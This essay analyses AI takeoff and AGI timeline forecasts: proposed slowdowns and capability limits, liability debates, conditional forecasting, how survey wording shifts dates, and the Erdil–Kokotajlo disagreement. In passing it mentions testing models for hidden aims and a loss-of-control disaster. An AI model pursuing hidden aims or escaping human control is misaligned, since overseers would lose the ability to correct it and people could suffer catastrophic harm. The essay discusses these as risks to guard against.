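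A takeoff that lasts 16 months instead of 12 is still moderate in Bostrom's classification, and world output would probably look much the same. The extra four months could help people test a model for hidden aims. The strategic effect depends on who else has to wait. If American companies were seven months ahead and China didn't adopt the rule, a four-month delay would use up more than half their lead, and the full twelve-month delay would leave them five months behind.

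Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions but calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. On that view, a domestic law can't be enough, however long its waiting periods are.

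### Limits on ability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, companies would agree on a limit and have to prove that their safeguards worked before going past it. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this requirement could delay a company by a week or by years, depending on how long it took to show that its safeguards were good enough.

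This requires a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures, which help its competitors.

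A limit on perplexity would leave a lot of progress unrestricted, because perplexity doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that developers use after the first stage of training to teach a model to solve problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply and offered to collaborate. Kaplan considers perplexity very useful for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Companies that had reached the limit could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, and would have a reason to do more of it.

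In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, stretching a 12-month takeoff to about 23 months (16 to 34 across the interval). Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies facing a limit would put far more effort into methods it didn't cover.

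OpenAI wants to limit how capable models are relative to people, and perplexity is also a poor guide to that. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse than people at most jobs. Regulators would have to learn from experience which abilities to expect at each level of perplexity, and the relationship would keep changing as training methods improved.

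### Who would pay for the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but many businesses run small custom models and could not afford the same process for each. A $5 million audit, he argued, would be trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion but might bankrupt a start-up.

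This objection is strong against rules that cover all AI developers, but weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, which small firms can't afford to train anyway. It also applies more to audits than to waiting periods, because a waiting period most slows the company whose new model would have sped up its research most, which is usually the leader. But even a narrow law could come to cover smaller developers as today's frontier abilities become cheaper, unless legislators raised the threshold.

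According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks's alternative was product liability. Companies would develop AI as they liked and pay for the harm it did, without an official approval system. The European Union's new strict liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it can't ensure safety by itself, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The usual economic reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $2 trillion could cause a $50 trillion disaster, liability would give it a reason to worry about only a twenty-fifth of the damage. It would pay no damages if a loss of control left no working courts.

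Others distrust the proposals because companies are making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf and Sacks both suspect self-interest, but Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, while Sacks opposes an approval system that the industry's biggest companies have asked for.

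So far the argument has led to little legislation. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation and no real enforcement.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They had explained in August that their forecasts were conditional on developers going as fast as technically feasible. Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year has a similar condition. Because these forecasts assume that policy doesn't interfere, a reader who wants to predict what will actually happen also has to estimate what policy will do.

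Suppose SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent, so the possibility of a slowdown makes SAR in 2027 slightly less likely than not. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can therefore give different dates if one expects Congress to act and the other ignores that possibility.

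Forecasts that are conditional on a policy choice are more useful to the people who make that choice. A president deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen in each case, and a single probability that already includes a guess about the president's decision is much less helpful. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions for this reason. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods of different lengths are an example of such conditional forecasts.

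Conditional forecasts are harder to check than unconditional ones. If governments impose a one-year pause and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues will be neither right nor wrong. A forecaster could also explain away a failure by pointing to a minor delay, so it helps to say beforehand what counts as a substantial one. By Lifland's figures, Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run shouldn't count as substantial.

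Governments are also more likely to impose a slowdown if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments would impose a slowdown in 60 percent of the fast cases but only 10 percent of the slow ones. Of every 100 possible futures, 65 would have no slowdown, and AI would be advancing fast in only 20 of those. The chance of fast progress among futures without a slowdown is therefore 31 percent, but it would be 50 percent if governments could not act at all. A forecast "absent a slowdown" should normally give the second figure, since the forecaster is trying to describe the technology. If the question doesn't make this clear, some forecasters may give the first figure instead.

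## How question wording moves forecasts, and what disagreement remains

Wording can move a forecast by decades, even on questions unrelated to policy. In an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, two questions that should have had almost the same answer produced dates 69 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered most people $50 to take part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. They kept the invitations vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be more likely to reply.

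The survey randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One group of 1,714 answered about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered about "full automation of labour", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

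Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities that individual answers implied for each year. The average reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047 for the question about every task, but reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116 for the question about every occupation.

The gap is hard to justify logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply would also do every part of a surgeon's job. Combining those tasks and deciding what to do next is also work, so "every task" should include it. There are also many tasks that nobody does for a living, so full automation of labour should, if anything, come first.

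The questions also differed in other ways, and only the one about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The averaged forecast for occupations reached 20 percent in about 2051, when the forecast for tasks had already passed 50 percent. Disruption alone could account for that only if it had at least a 60 percent chance of preventing full automation by 2051.

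Before answering about all occupations, respondents had also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about these jobs may have brought specific obstacles to mind. Some people may also have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues at RAND seem to have made this mistake in their summary, where they describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

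The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurs across surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, put full automation of labour 122 years away. The 2025 journal version of the later paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives dates that imply gaps of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

How respondents had to express their uncertainty also affected their forecasts. Half gave the year by which a milestone would be 10, 50 or 90 percent likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would be reached by certain years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, although the definition was identical.

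In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers and found that opinion about occupations was extremely polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents thought full automation was almost impossible and another thought it was almost certain. The 2116 date falls between the two groups and describes neither well.

Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance of automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This would make it harder to cite only the date that suits an argument. Of seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date and none gave only the later one. But combining the questions makes sense only if respondents thought both were about the same event. If many of them had adoption in mind for one and ability for the other, the combined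 figure doesn't forecast either one.

The survey also asked about takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Expectations about the speed of takeoff had hardly changed since 2016, even though researchers now expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive 14 years earlier.

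### Newer surveys and lower bars

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the six years before that. Katja Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were coming soon.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The word "cognitive" excludes all physical work, which makes this milestone much easier to reach than the one in Grace's survey. The participants also chose to take part in an AI forecasting exercise, so they may be unusually interested in rapid progress.

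In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The experts' median was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI, an AI has to beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

Those dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' date would be later. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert thought the milestone 75 percent likely by 2065, assuming it comes this century. Given an 80 percent chance that it does, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the probability under that assumption reaches 62.5 percent, in about 2057. That date is approximate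 because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

The 2050 date also shows that definitions can't explain every difference between surveys. The institute's milestone excludes physical work, covers only 90% of the remaining tasks and allows AI to be more expensive than people. These differences should make it arrive before the milestone in Grace's survey. The experts still gave a slightly later date, although they answered two and a half years further into the AI boom. They were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could add some delay, but much of the difference is probably because the two surveys asked different people.

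The same experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, while the median expert's answers imply about a 20 percent chance of agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because a few high estimates can raise an average more than a median. But it suggests that some experts expect a huge transformation from AI that would not meet the institute's definition of AGI.

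Questions about future agreement can also confuse readers. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. Its report originally presented the answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its account, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

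The two quantities can be far apart. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30 percent likely, and expects nearly everyone to recognise it if it happens, should predict that hardly anyone will choose "rapid", because that is the most likely result. Someone who is sure that progress will be borderline might predict that half the panel will choose it.

Forecasting platforms have to use narrower definitions because they need to settle each question. They can check whether an AI has passed a named test, but can't easily check whether it could do most economically valuable work. An AI might pass every test a question names and still be unable to manage a project for a month, so dates from platforms tend to be earlier than dates for broader definitions of AGI. On Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026,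 as Sarma and colleagues report.

A platform's rules can still be harder to meet in some respects. Some platforms' rules include a robotics test, for example, whereas the institute's definition leaves out physical work.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the software feedback loop

Forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median answers as 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18 percent when forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The groups were so small that replacing one or two people could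 have changed the medians noticeably.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation, published on 27 November 2026, with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel asked how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20 percent, and Kokotajlo said over 50 percent.

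Even here the wording varied a little. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance for the next three years, a period that runs almost to the end of 2029. Erdil also meant a particular kind of explosion, in which AI makes about ten years of progress in six months.

Erdil thinks the main disagreement is about how far the software feedback loop would run on a fixed stock of chips, and doubts that it would keep going through many orders of magnitude. If software normally became three times as efficient every year, ten years of software progress would let the same chips do about 59,000 times as much. Erdil can accept that the loop could start and still think it unlikely to get anywhere near that far.

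Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, although it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear fairly quickly.

The second step could account for the whole gap between them. Suppose both thought full automation of AI research was 80 percent likely before 2029. If one gave it a 70 percent chance of leading to an explosion and the other gave it 20 percent, their overall forecasts would be 56 and 16 percent. Erdil may also expect this automation to take longer. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but this seems to refer to work in general, which could take much longer to automate than AI research.

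Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Neither thought 20 percent and 50 percent were hugely different. Both thought even the lower figure required a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. They still disagreed about policy, since Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

They also disagreed about how future AI would treat people once it far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's AI mostly seems nice. No definition of takeoff could settle these disagreements, because two people could agree on the date of superintelligence and still have opposite expectations of life afterwards.

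### Agreeing about ability and disagreeing about growth

Moll and Imas accept an explosion in AI's abilities but not in economic growth. Erdil is more doubtful about a rapid explosion in abilities, but thinks explosive growth will be possible once AI can broadly replace human labour. Calling all three sceptics without saying what each one doubts would be misleading.

They would still disagree about growth if they agreed on a definition of AGI, because their disagreement depends largely on whether very capable AI could overcome obstacles to its own use, such as regulation and opposition from workers.

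Current evidence does little to settle this. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Newer tools may well have reversed the slowdown, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

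A study of Danish workers found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market through early 2024. People who expect slow growth can cite this as support, but those who expect fast growth can reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity and that today's AI is far weaker than the AI they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues suspect that nobody will be able to settle the question until much more capable systems face the obstacles to fast growth, by which time a forecast would be less useful.

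The disagreement also does not split neatly between economists and technologists. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel in November 2025, it found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. The economists who write essays about growth and the executives who predict explosive change may not be typical of their professions.

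Similar forecasts can also conceal disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists with similar numbers gave very different reasons. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without needing more staff. These groups would react in opposite ways to a fall in AI share prices, so their forecasts might not stay similar for long.

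### RAND's three groups

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of current systems, with help from AI-assisted research, to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning also needs new ideas. Some of them expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may expect AGI soon but doubt that it will transform the economy quickly.

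The third group is the most useful part of the scheme because it separates doubts about the technology from doubts about its effects, so a forecaster can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other. Moll and Imas fit this group well. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, clearly fits the second group.

Kokotajlo fits the maximalist position less well. Sarma and colleagues call *AI 2027* its most detailed statement, and he does forecast early dates. But they also describe maximalists as thinking that better algorithms matter little compared with more computing power. Kokotajlo expects an explosion driven largely by better algorithms, which is why he thinks it could happen on a fixed stock of chips. A limit on new chips would undermine his forecast much less directly than it would undermine a forecast based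 on scaling.

Erdil belongs with the paradigm shift advocates on timing, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes Erdil as believing that scaling current systems won't be enough. But that label leaves out that Erdil expects more dramatic growth than almost any economist does. Sarma and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the economic skeptics' position, but the two also have doubts about the technology, and question whether AI can do open-ended research.

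These problems arise because each group combines answers to several questions. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether current methods are enough for AGI, how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, and how quickly it would spread. Even two possible answers to each would give eight combinations. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are idealised and that many people hold mixed views. Recording a forecaster's answer to each question is more informative than choosing a label, particularly for anyone who wants to know which new evidence should change that forecaster's mind.

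### A checklist for comparing two forecasts

A reader should check five things about each of two forecasts before deciding that they conflict. The table lists these for Kokotajlo's forecast in Patel's interview and the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

| Check | Kokotajlo | The institute's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Measure: what is supposed to change? | AI ability | AI ability, as judged by the panel |
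| Start: where does the change begin? | Full automation of AI research | No starting level, because the forecast is only a date |
| End: what counts as the finish? | AI more competent than any human expert | AI on the market that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90 percent of their non-physical tasks |
| Policy condition: what does the forecast assume governments and companies do? | No substantial slowdown | None stated |
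| Probability or median: what does the number mean? | More than 50 percent likely before 2029 | An even chance by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

After the last check, both forecasts can be stated in the same form. The institute's median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it did, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039, and presumably a lower one before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AGI before 2029 above 50 percent.

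Kokotajlo's endpoint is harder to reach than the institute's, so the difference in definitions makes the gap larger. Some of the difference could come from the policy condition, or from the time most of the panel would need to agree that AGI had arrived. But even if agreement took two years, the panel would still have to think AGI is much less likely than Kokotajlo does, so most of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.
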